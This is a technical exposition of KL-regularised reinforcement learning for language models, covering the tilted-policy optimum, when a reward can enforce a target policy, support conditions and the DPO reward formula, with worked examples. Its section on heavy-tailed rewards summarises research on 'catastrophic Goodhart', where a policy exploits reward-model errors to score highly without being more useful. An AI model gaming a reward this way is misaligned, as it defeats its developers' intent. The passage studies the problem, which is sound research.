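# Which target policies a reward can enforce under KL-regularised reinforcement learning

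## The objective, its optimum and what it means to enforce a policy

Reinforcement learning changes a system's behaviour so that it collects more of a numerical score, the reward. When developers apply it to a language model that already writes fluent text, they usually subtract from the reward a penalty for drifting from the model's earlier behaviour. They measure the drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory, and the combination is called KL-regularised reinforcement learning. It is the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model of people's preferences supplies the reward. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, gives the same objective for training on verifiable rewards, where the reward comes instead from a checker that marks answers right or wrong.

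Most work starts with a reward and studies the behaviour it produces. A developer may instead start with a target behaviour, specified down to how often the model should give each answer, and want to know whether any reward would make exactly that behaviour the optimum of training. Much of the answer follows from a short formula for the optimum, so the formula comes first.

### The objective

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and this assignment is its policy, π. For a single prompt, π(y) is the probability of answer y and r(y) is its reward. The reference policy, π_ref, is a second policy that stays fixed throughout training. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early use of this set-up with human judgments, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues initialised the trained policy as a copy of the reference. According to the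 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reference is often the model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers and before any reinforcement learning.

The KL divergence of π from the reference is the average, over answers drawn from π, of the log-ratio between the two policies:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log [π(y)/π_ref(y)]

Take a prompt with just three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference almost always gives A. The developer's target policy, π_T, gives C half the time and divides the rest between B and A. With natural logarithms the divergence comes out in nats:

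| Answer | Reference | Target | Log-ratio | Target × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.2 | −1.504 | −0.301 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.3 | 1.204 | 0.361 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.5 | 3.912 | 1.956 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | | 2.016 |

So KL(π_T‖π_ref) is about 2.02 nats, and nearly all of it comes from C, which is fifty times as likely under the target as under the reference. In the reverse order, KL(π_ref‖π_T) is only 1.21 nats.

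The objective subtracts this divergence from the average reward, at a price β > 0:

J(π) = E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

Here E_π[r] is the average reward of answers drawn from π. The three-answer example uses β = 0.1 throughout, so moving from the reference to the target adds a KL penalty of 0.1 × 2.016, or about 0.20 units of reward. The move improves J only if it raises the average reward by more than this penalty.

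Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for using the penalty. It keeps some randomness in the policy and keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the learned reward is trustworthy. In their style tasks, it also helped define the task, since the human judges rated style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. A language model produces its answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and implementations often apply the penalty at each token as a difference of log-probabilities. Those differences add up to the log-ratio of the whole answer, so for a single answer to a single prompt, treating the answer as one choice gives the same total penalty.

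### The optimum

Suppose that the reference gives every answer some positive probability. For a given reward, multiply each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescale so that the results sum to one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

This is the tilted policy, and Z is its normaliser. The claim is that π* maximises J and that no other policy does. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, go through the argument for a policy class with no restrictions at all, and it takes a few lines. Begin with J written out as a sum:

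J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y)/π_ref(y)]

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The denominator is Z π*(y), by the definition of the tilted policy:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (Z π*(y))]

Z does not depend on the answer and the probabilities π(y) sum to one, so log Z comes out of the sum:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

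The reward and the reference now appear only through Z and π*. Changing π changes only the second term, which penalises any difference from π*.

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical policies. This follows from log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = π*(y)/π(y) and averaging over answers y drawn from π turns the left side into −KL(π‖π*). The right side becomes the total probability that π* gives to the answers π can produce, minus one, which is at most zero, so KL(π‖π*) ≥ 0. Equality holds only if the ratio is 1 on every answer π can produce, and then π and π* are the same policy. Any policy π other than π* therefore falls short of the maximum, β log Z, by β KL(π‖π*).

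Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, stresses that this argument needs no derivatives or convexity theory. Fan instead sets the derivative of J to zero, with a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one, and recovers the same formula. He then gets uniqueness from strict concavity. Average reward is linear in π and the penalty is strictly convex, so if two different policies tied for the best score, the policy halfway between them would score higher than both.

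Z must be finite, a mild condition that always holds when there are finitely many answers. Dymetman notes that with infinitely many, a reward bounded above is enough. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) points out that a policy has an infinite penalty, and so J = −∞, if it gives positive probability to an answer that the reference never gives.

In practice, training averages J over many prompts. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) observes that, when all policies are available, the choice made for one prompt does not constrain the choice for another, so the best overall policy is the tilted policy for each prompt. This optimum is unique only on prompts that occur in training. A prompt that is never drawn adds nothing to the average, so the objective does not constrain the policy there.

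### A reward for the best answer

Suppose the developer decides that C is the right answer and gives it reward 1, with 0 for A and B. At β = 0.1 the factor for C is exp(10), about 22,026. Its weight rises from 0.01 to about 220, against 0.90 and 0.09 for the others. The tilted policy then gives C with probability 0.9955, A with 0.0041 and B with 0.0004. Here is how it compares with some other policies under the same reward:

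| Policy | Average reward | KL from reference | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Target (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.500 | 2.016 | 0.298 |
| Always C | 1.000 | 4.605 | 0.5395 |
| Tilted policy | 0.9955 | 4.556 | 0.5399 |

The target policy's objective value is 0.242 below the maximum, which is 0.1 times its divergence from the tilted policy (2.416 nats), as the identity requires. The policy that always answers C comes within 0.0005 of the maximum but does not reach it.

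A smaller reward for C does not fix this. A reward of 0.46 lowers C's probability to one half, but A then has probability of about 0.455 and B about 0.045, while the target gives A 0.2 and B 0.3. Answers with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference, which is ten to one for A and B. A reward that produces the target must therefore assign A and B different values, even though the developer may have said nothing about them except that neither is C.

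The reward and β enter the formula only as the ratio r/β, so multiplying both by the same positive number does not change the optimum, as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) also points out. For example, a reward of 10 for C at β = 1 gives the same policy as a reward of 1 at β = 0.1.

### Where the formula came from

The tilted policy is much older than language models. In statistical physics it is the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, with reward in place of negative energy and β in place of temperature. Dymetman traces its history into control theory, where Todorov in 2007 studied decision problems whose control costs are KL divergences and found optimal policies of this form. Kappen had independently reached related results in 2005. Ziebart derived the case of a uniform reference in 2010 while working on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

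Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues on fine-tuning sequence models, and mentioned the optimum only in passing. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) gave a proof for language models in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, showing that maximising penalised reward is the same problem as minimising KL(π‖π*). Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula for the optimum as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the tilted policy as the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) adds that the proof is mathematically the same as the one that justifies variational inference, a standard way of approximating a posterior. Dymetman concludes that the language-model literature largely rediscovered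 what other fields already had.

### Enforcing a policy

Suppose the reference and β are fixed and the reward can vary. A target policy is enforceable if some reward makes it the only maximiser of J, assuming exact maximisation over all policies. The maximiser depends on r and β only through r/β, so a target that is enforceable at one β is enforceable at every other, as long as nothing limits the size of the reward.

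The definition requires the target to be the only optimum because, without a penalty, a reward that is the same for every answer makes every policy optimal, including the target, yet enforces none of them. With the penalty, each reward has exactly one optimum. A target is therefore enforceable exactly when it is a tilted version of the reference.

In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) want a model to learn a new task while keeping a set share of its old behaviour. They first specify the mixture of old and new behaviour they want, then choose the reward so that this mixture is the optimum.

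With a KL penalty, a reward that scores one text at a time can control how often a feature appears across a model's texts. Suppose a developer wants half of the texts to mention women, and one in five of the reference's texts does. An extra reward of β log 4 for each text that mentions a woman multiplies the weight of those texts by four, so the optimum is an even split. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues consider the same goal and write that reward maximisation cannot define such a constraint, because a reward scores one text at a time. That is right without the penalty, where an even split can tie for the best score but can never be the only optimum. With the penalty, their claim is too strong, but they are right in the sense that the reward depends on the reference as well as on the developer's goal, since the developer must know the figure of one in five to set it.

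Enforceability in this sense depends only on J. It tells us whether a suitable reward exists, but not whether anyone can express that reward. A learned reward model can represent only some functions, and a checker that marks answers right or wrong can assign only two values. In the three-answer example, at least two answers must therefore get the same mark and keep their reference ratio. The target changes the ratio of every pair, so no such checker yields the target at any β. Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out that the optimum may also lie outside the set of policies that a given network can represent. They treat choosing a target and approximating it as separate tasks, each of which can fail in its own way.

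Training may not reach the optimum, even when the reward is expressible and the network could represent the target. Practical algorithms optimise surrogates for J, and Fan does not claim that they attain its exact maximum. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues found that models trained with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences from the reference, so they began adjusting β during training to keep the divergence near a chosen value. For one reward, one reference and one β, there is a single optimum with a single divergence. Unless the seed also changed the learned reward, at most one of the divergences they saw could have matched the optimum's.

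## Which targets the support of the reference allows

A target is enforceable exactly when it is a tilted version of the reference. Tilting multiplies each reference probability by a positive number, so zero probabilities stay zero and positive ones stay positive. With finitely many answers, this is the only restriction. A reward can therefore enforce any target that has the same support as the reference, and no others, where the support of a policy is the set of answers to which it gives positive probability.

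For a prompt with finitely many possible answers and any β > 0, some finite reward makes π_T the only maximiser of J if and only if π_T and π_ref have the same support.

### The proof

Suppose that a finite reward r makes π_T the only maximiser. The reference has zero KL penalty against itself, so its value of J is its average reward, which is finite. A policy that gives positive probability to an answer outside the reference's support has J = −∞, so it cannot be the maximiser. The derivation of the tilted policy still holds for the remaining policies, so π_T(y) must equal π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Every factor is positive and finite on the reference's support, so π_T gives positive probability to every answer that the reference can give. Dymetman likewise notes that if a reference is positive everywhere, so are its tilted versions.

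For the converse, suppose that the two supports are equal. On the shared support, set

r(y) = β log [π_T(y)/π_ref(y)]

and give every other answer any finite reward, say zero. Both probabilities are positive on the support, so r is finite. Multiplying π_ref(y) by exp(r(y)/β) now gives π_T(y). These numbers already sum to one, so Z = 1 and the tilted policy is π_T. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* relies on this half of the result when it treats a model's scaled log-ratio to its reference as a reward for which the model is already optimal.

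If the reference has full support, the enforceable targets are therefore all the full-support policies. The running example has a reference of (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) over the answers A, B and C and a target of (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). All six numbers are positive, so some reward enforces the target. Every policy over three answers can be drawn as a point in a triangle with a corner for each answer. The enforceable targets are all the points except those on the edges and corners. The excluded points are a small part of the triangle, but they include targets that a developer might well name first, such as "always give the right answer" or "never say this".

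Equality of supports is a symmetric condition, so if a reward can take the reference to the target, another reward can take the target back to the reference. Training in several rounds, with each round's optimum as the next round's reference, does not make more targets reachable, because each round leaves the support unchanged. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) studies one family of models, ProRL, whose training periodically resets the reference in this way. Such resets can move a policy far from where it began, but with exact optimisation and finite rewards they cannot add an answer that the original reference ruled out.

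### Answers the reference never gives

If the reference in the example were (0.91, 0.09, 0) instead, C would be impossible. A reward of a million for C would leave its weight at zero, because zero times exp(10,000,000) is zero.

An infinite reward for C would not help, because a policy that sometimes gives C would then have both an infinite average reward and an infinite penalty, so J would be undefined. The developer has to change the reference instead, for example by first training the model on sample answers that include C, or by removing whatever rule excluded C.

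A finite reward can raise C's probability to one half even when the reference probability is tiny, such as one in a trillion, provided it is not zero. A less likely answer needs a larger reward, so a limit on the reward's size can still rule out a target that the support allows.

### Answers the target never gives

Now restore the original reference and suppose that the developer wants the model always to answer C. The reference gives A and B positive probability, so no finite reward will do. Rewards can only approach the target. If A and B earn nothing and C earns g, the probability of C is

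π*(C) = 0.01 exp(g/β) / [0.99 + 0.01 exp(g/β)]

which is below one for every finite g. At β = 0.1 the values are:

| Reward for C | Probability of C | Amount by which "always C" misses the maximum of J |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.5 | 0.069 |
| 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.0010 |
| 1.15 | 0.999 | 0.0001 |
| 1.38 | 0.9999 | 0.00001 |

After the second row, each further tenfold reduction in the error rate requires another β log 10, or about 0.23, units of reward. The last column is −β log π*(C), which is the divergence of "always C" from the optimum multiplied by the penalty weight β.

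A direct calculation also shows that "always C" is never optimal. Moving a small probability ε from C to A lowers the expected reward by εg and the penalty by at least βε log(90/ε), where 90 is the ratio of A's reference probability to C's. The logarithm grows without limit as ε shrinks, so for any g, the penalty falls by more than the reward when ε is small enough. With g = 1, this holds for any ε below about 0.0041, which is also the probability that the tilted policy gives to A.

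The same thing happens when the target excludes some answers but not others. Suppose that A is wrong and a checker gives reward 1 to both B and C. At β = 0.1 the optimum still gives A with probability 0.0004. Wu and colleagues prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards like this one, the optimum has exactly the reference's support for any β above zero. As β falls to zero, the optimum approaches the reference conditioned on being right, which here is (0, 0.9, 0.1). They also show that this limit is exactly the policy with the least divergence from the reference among those with an average reward of 1. A hard requirement on the average reward can therefore rule out an answer that a finite reward only makes rare, although B and C still keep the nine-to-one ratio they had in the reference.

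A developer who can assign a reward of minus infinity can reach these targets exactly, because such a reward multiplies an answer's weight by exp(−∞) = 0. If A and B both get minus infinity, "always C" is the only policy whose J is not minus infinity. With such rewards allowed, the enforceable targets are all those whose support lies inside the reference's. In practice, this amounts to removing answers, which a developer can do with a filter and no training. A reward of plus infinity for C cannot single out a target in this way, since every policy that ever gives C then ties with an infinite J.

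If the reference has full support, a reward can enforce policies arbitrarily close to a target that it cannot enforce exactly. Mixing the target with a small fraction ε of the reference gives such a policy, because the mixture has full support. How much the remaining gap matters depends on the target. For a style of writing, a policy that is right 99.99% of the time may be as good as one that is always right. But if an answer must never appear across a billion conversations, a 0.01% failure rate means a hundred thousand appearances, and a filter outside the policy is the better tool.

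### One test for each prompt

The discussion so far has covered a single prompt, but a real policy responds to many, and its support can differ between them. For example, a reference might sometimes refuse a dangerous request but never refuse a request for the time. Since the choice made for one prompt does not constrain the choice for another, the developer compares the supports separately at each prompt. A mismatch at any prompt used in training makes the whole target policy unenforceable.

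How often training draws a prompt does not affect this test, as long as it sometimes does. Multiplying a prompt's contribution to J by a positive weight does not change the best policy for that prompt, so J determines the exact optimum for a prompt drawn once in a million times as fully as for the most common one. J does not constrain the policy on a prompt that training never draws, so no reward can enforce a target there, even if the supports match. A trained network's behaviour on such a prompt depends on how it generalises.

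### Infinitely many answers

If answers can be of any length, there are infinitely many of them, and equal supports no longer guarantee that a target is enforceable. Two distributions are mutually absolutely continuous if they give zero probability to exactly the same sets of answers. For a list of separate answers, even an infinite one, this is the same as having equal supports. For continuous quantities, such as the torque of a robot's motor, every single value has probability zero, so the definition has to refer to sets. Dymetman extends the identity behind the tilted policy from lists of answers to spaces that include such quantities. A target is enforceable if it and the reference are mutually absolutely continuous and KL(π_T‖π_ref) is finite. These conditions are also necessary if one compares only policies whose average reward and penalty are both finite.

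The divergence can be infinite even when the reference and the target both give every answer positive probability. Suppose the answers are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the reference gives answer n probability 1/2ⁿ, and the target gives it probability proportional to 1/n². The log-ratio of target to reference grows roughly like 0.69n, so its average under the target is a sum of terms roughly proportional to 1/n, and this sum diverges. The target's penalty is therefore infinite, so its J is −∞ if its average reward is finite and undefined if its average reward is infinite.

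The reward must also have a finite normaliser, Z. The log-ratio reward from the proof always does, since its Z is 1, but other rewards may not. With the same reference, if answer n earns a reward of n, the policy that always gives answer n has a penalty of about 0.69βn, so its J is n(1 − 0.69β). If β is below about 1.44, J grows without limit as n increases, so there is no best policy. If β is above about 1.44, Z is finite and there is a single optimum.

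### Heavy-tailed rewards

In that example a stronger penalty restores the optimum, but no penalty is strong enough if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than exp(−tx) for every t > 0. Z, the average of exp(r/β) under the reference, is then infinite at every β.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean under the reference, then for any average reward M and any divergence ε > 0, some policy has an average reward above M and a divergence below ε. The proof constructs a policy whose reward exceeds a threshold t with probability about c/t, for a constant c, which raises the average by at least about c. The divergence is at most about (c/t) log(1/q), where q is the reference's chance of exceeding t, and heavy tails make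 log(1/q) grow more slowly than t. Raising t therefore drives the divergence to zero while preserving the gain in average reward.

Suppose, for instance, that under the reference the reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1. Its average is 1.5. Here are two ways to raise the average by about 15:

| Threshold | Chance of exceeding it under the reference | Chance under the new policy | Divergence (nats) |
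|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |

The second policy behaves like the reference in all but one of every 100,000 answers and gets the same extra reward with about one five-hundredth of the divergence. Since the average reward can be made arbitrarily large with almost no penalty, J has no upper bound and the reward does not enforce any target policy.

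Kwa and colleagues consider learned reward models, so they split the reward into the true usefulness of an answer plus an error. If usefulness is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, policies can stay close to the reference while their reward goes to infinity and their usefulness ends up no higher than the reference's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. They also prove that if usefulness and error are both light-tailed and independent, and usefulness has no upper limit, the usefulness of the optimum grows without bound as the penalty weakens. They concede that real errors are probably not independent of usefulness.

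Heavy-tailed rewards do not shrink the set of enforceable targets, because a reward that enforces a target cannot be heavy-tailed under the reference. For the log-ratio reward, the average of exp(r/β) under the reference is 1, so the probability under the reference of a reward above x is at most exp(−x/β). The danger comes from heavy-tailed errors in a reward that was meant to enforce a target.

There is little evidence on whether real reward models have such errors. Kwa and colleagues tested two models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 short texts by a Llama chat model with Starling only. The scores of the chat model's texts were close to a normal distribution, which is light-tailed, and only Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They then searched for token strings that Starling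 scored unusually high. The best one was so improbable under the chat model that giving it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They did not search every string, and they examined only the models' scores because they had no direct measure of the errors.

The theorem also does not apply literally to a language model with a limited context. Kwa and colleagues point out that such a model has finitely many inputs, so its rewards are bounded and cannot be heavy-tailed in the technical sense. A unique optimum exists, but it may still be bad, since a single wrongly scored answer with an enormous reward can receive nearly all the probability. They also do not claim that training would settle on the policies in their proof, which are one high-scoring family among others. They think reward and divergence would more likely grow together.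 Clipping the reward to a fixed interval removes the heavy tail but can introduce another error. In their example, clipping removes a trading agent's incentive to account for very large gains and losses.

### Whether language models have full support

A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and rescales the results to sum to one. Because the exponential of a finite number is positive, Wu and colleagues conclude that an unmasked softmax gives positive probability to every finite answer that the generation rules permit. In theory, the reference therefore has full support, and a reward can enforce any full-support target.

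Practical systems depart from this in several ways, and the effect depends on which of three distributions they alter: the reference in the penalty, the policy being trained, or the sampling distribution, which produces the answers the system learns from.

Truncated sampling is the most common departure from full support. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If the three answers in the example are single tokens, top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps A and B, which together have probability 0.99, and drops C. If the developer uses this truncated distribution as the reference in the penalty, C has probability zero and no reward can produce the target (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). If only the sampling is truncated, J and its optimum don't change, but training never samples C and so cannot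 learn its reward.

Recent training methods mostly keep the full softmax in the penalty and truncate the sampling. *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its top-k rule truncates the distribution that collects the data, not the model's own softmax. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) scores answers with the untruncated reference but considers sampling from a truncated one to estimate the normaliser Z. It gives the resulting error as the difference between the logarithms of the two normalisers, which can be large. In the example, with a reward of 1 for C, Z is about 221 under the full reference but 1 under the truncated one, which cannot produce any rewarded answer, so the logarithm is off by 5.4. The loss of probability compounds over long answers. A rule that removed 5% of the probability at each token would leave only 0.6% of the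 original after 100 tokens.

Other systems truncate the trained policy too. In 2022 *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* introduced an algorithm that sets the probability of every token outside the top-p set to zero during training. A periodically refreshed copy of the policy determines that set. For DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek (2025) uses truncated sampling to avoid training on extremely improbable tokens, records which tokens the sampler excluded, and excludes the same tokens from the policy when computing the update. DeepSeek reports that combining this with top-p sampling keeps the model's language consistent. In *Stale but Stable*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) switch top-p truncation off because their analysis requires that the sampler can produce whatever the trained policy can.

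In both of these truncating systems, the set of excluded tokens changes as the policy changes, so there is no single support to compare with the target. The theorem therefore does not determine which targets are enforceable. If the excluded tokens stayed the same throughout training, the theorem would apply to the answers that remain.

Some masks are deliberate and fixed. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026) trains a dialogue model that picks a strategy from a list and then writes a reply. The authors compute the strategy's probability over only the permitted labels, and the reply's over the ordinary vocabulary. A target that uses an unlisted strategy therefore fails the support test. A target for the reply has to pass the test only on the ordinary vocabulary.

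A length limit effectively masks every answer that exceeds it. If generation stops at 4,000 tokens, no reward can make the policy produce a 5,000-token proof, and a text cut off at the limit counts as an answer itself. The limit also makes the set of answers finite, so the conditions for infinite sets don't apply.

Finite precision is the least visible of these departures. Yang and colleagues note that the softmax satisfies their support condition "in exact arithmetic", and they list low-precision numerics as one reason sampling and training engines produce different results with the same weights. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic with five exponent bits, probabilities below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ round to zero, so a token's probability becomes zero when its score is more than about 17 below the top score. In 32-bit arithmetic, the gap has to be about 104. Software usually computes the penalty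 from log-probabilities, which stay finite in such cases, so rounding is more likely to remove a token from the samples than from the reference in the penalty.

Sampling the reference cannot show that an answer lies outside its support. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 independent attempts without a success, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 0.00037, at 95% confidence. They use "empirical support" to mean the questions that a model gets right at least once in a fixed number of attempts. That set can grow or shrink during training while the support in the theorem's sense stays the same. To check whether a particular answer is in the support, a developer can run its text through the reference and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens, using the same masks and length limit as in training. If the sum is finite, the answer is in the support, even if it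 is too unlikely to appear in any practical number of samples.

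## Writing down the reward that produces the target

When a target has the same support as its reference, some reward enforces it. The proof of that result used one such reward, β times the log-ratio of target to reference. Adding a constant for each prompt gives all the others:

r(x, y) = β log [π_T(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + c(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer to it, and c can be any function of the prompt alone. Outside the support, the reward can take any finite value.

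### Why no other reward works

Every reward of this form enforces the target. Adding c to all the rewards for a prompt multiplies every weight π_ref exp(r/β) by exp(c/β), which cancels when the weights are rescaled to sum to one.

For the other direction, suppose that some reward r makes π_T the optimum. On the support, the formula for the tilted policy gives

π_T(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

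Dividing by π_ref, taking logarithms and multiplying by β turns this into

r(x, y) = β log [π_T(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z does not depend on the answer, so the last term depends only on the prompt, and r has the stated form. The constant c(x) is β log Z(x), which is the maximum of J for that prompt.

In the running example, with β = 0.1 and c = 0, the rewards are about −0.150, 0.120 and 0.391. Tilting the reference by them recovers the target:

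| Answer | Reference | Reward | exp(r/β) | Reference × exp(r/β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | −0.150 | 0.222 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.120 | 3.333 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.391 | 50 | 0.5 |

The last column already sums to one. Under the target, the average reward is 0.202 and the penalty is also 0.202, so J is zero. Every other policy has a negative J, including the reference, for which J is −0.121.

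A developer who prefers not to use negative rewards can add 0.150 to all three, which gives 0, 0.271 and 0.542. The weights become 0.90, 1.35 and 2.25, which sum to 4.5, and dividing by 4.5 gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 again. So the reward that produces this target gives B half as much as C, although the developer may have thought only C deserved a reward.

### Checking a candidate reward

A developer who already has a reward can test it against the target by subtracting β times the log-ratio from the reward of each answer. The target is the optimum if and only if the result is the same for every answer on the support. Here is the test for two candidates, computed before rounding:

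| Answer | β × log-ratio | Candidate 1 | Difference | Candidate 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.150 | 0 | 0.150 | 0 | 0.150 |
| B | 0.120 | 0 | −0.120 | 0.271 | 0.150 |
| C | 0.391 | 1 | 0.609 | 0.542 | 0.150 |

Candidate 1 fails because it rewards only C, while candidate 2 passes. If there are several prompts, each can have its own constant, so only answers to the same prompt need to give the same constant.

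When a reward fails to enforce the target, the differences also determine which policy it does enforce. If d(y) is the difference for answer y, then π_ref exp(r/β) equals π_T exp(d/β), so the optimum is the target multiplied by exp(d/β) and normalised. Suppose the developer rounds the correct rewards to −0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. Rounding changes no reward by more than 0.05, but it shifts the optimum from (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) to about (0.13, 0.27, 0.60). The effect of an error depends on its size relative to β. An error of β log 2 in one answer's reward, or 0.07 here, doubles that answer's weight relative to the others.

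Nobody can list every answer a language model might give, but the test also works on pairs. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, base their analysis on the ratio of two answers' probabilities at the optimum, in which Z cancels:

log [π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

If the right side differs from log [π_T(y₁)/π_T(y₂)] for even one pair, the reward does not enforce the target. Agreement on a sample of pairs is less conclusive, because it leaves the other answers unchecked.

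### Theorem 1 of the DPO paper

The best-known use of the inverse formula is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers that people have ranked, without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards. They substitute the inverse formula for each reward. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so c(x) cancels, and the predicted preference depends only on the policy and the reference. They prove in Theorem 1 that this substitution does not narrow the range of rewards the method can represent.

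Two rewards are equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences under the Bradley–Terry model and have the same optimum under the KL penalty. The theorem states that if β is positive and the reference gives every answer to every prompt a positive probability, then every reward is equivalent to one of the form β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π.

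To prove this, let r be any reward and π_r its tilted policy. The calculation above gives r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Subtracting β log Z(x) leaves β log(π_r/π_ref), which has the required form and is in the same class as r because the two differ only by a function of the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call this subtraction a projection. In the example, it takes (0, 0.271, 0.542) to (−0.150, 0.120, 0.391). It takes the reward of 1 for C alone to (−0.540, −0.540, 0.460), which is in a different class from the first and whose tilted policy gives C with probability 0.9955.

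Their appendix also proves that each class contains only one reward of this form. Suppose two such rewards in the same class, with policies π and π′, differ by f(x). Then π′(y|x) = π(y|x) exp(f(x)/β) for every answer. Summing over answers gives 1 = exp(f(x)/β), so f is zero and the two rewards are the same.

Theorem 1 shows that every reward class has a policy form. A developer who starts with a target policy needs the converse, that every allowed policy has a reward. This follows from the inverse formula, because the log-ratio is a finite reward whenever the supports match. With a full-support reference, the two results pair each reward class with exactly one full-support policy. This pairing excludes policies such as "always C", which no finite reward enforces.

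The assumption about the reference matters when some answers have zero probability under it. If the reference never gave C, two rewards that differed only on C would have the same optimum. They would still imply different preferences between C and A, so they would not be equivalent, and no log-ratio could represent both. The inverse formula still holds in this case because it applies only to answers the reference can give. The proof also needs Z to be finite, which the appendix does not list as an assumption.

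c(x) does not change the optimum, but it can affect training. Rafailov and colleagues warn that without the β log Z term, standard algorithms' gradient estimates could be very noisy. A common remedy is to subtract an estimate of that term from the reward.

### One reference and one β

A reward enforces a given target only for the reference and β that went into it. The reward (−0.150, 0.120, 0.391) has these optima under other settings:

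| Reference | β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) | 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) | 0.2 | 0.644 | 0.249 | 0.107 |
| (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.038 | 0.960 |
| Uniform | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.062 | 0.934 |

Scaling the reward along with β restores the target, but a new reference requires new rewards. With a uniform reference, for example, the target needs rewards of only −0.051, −0.011 and 0.041. The original reward for C is far too high in that case, because much of it offset the low probability of C under the old reference.

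The same problem arises when training resets the reference partway through, as some methods do. Suppose the first round reaches the target exactly, the developer makes the resulting policy the new reference, and training continues with the old reward. The second optimum is the original reference tilted twice, which is the same as tilting it once at half the β. It is listed in the table as (0.002, 0.038, 0.960). To keep the policy at the target after the reset, the developer would need a reward that is equal for all three answers.

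The same reward values that make one model give C half the time make another give it almost always, so a reward does not describe a goal that a developer can reuse unchanged on another model.

### Whether the formula is circular

To compute the reward, a developer needs the probability that the target assigns to each answer. With only three answers, a developer who has those probabilities doesn't need training, because a random number generator can draw from (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) directly.

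The objection is weaker for language models, partly because the formula needs the target only up to a constant factor. If g(y) is proportional to π_T(y), then β log [g(y)/π_ref(y)] differs from the log-ratio reward by a constant and enforces the same target, so the developer doesn't have to sum g over all possible texts to turn it into probabilities. Scoring a text is also often much easier than producing texts with the right frequencies. A developer may have a formula that scores any text but no practical way to sample from the target, and training can then produce a model that samples from it.

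The objection still applies when the target is specified only by examples, such as one writer's essays. The developer then has no formula for the probability of a new essay and would have to estimate that probability before computing a reward. Ordinary supervised training on the essays is more direct.

Other targets are given as a formula or as a property that the finished policy should have. Each case below shows how much of the target a developer has to know.

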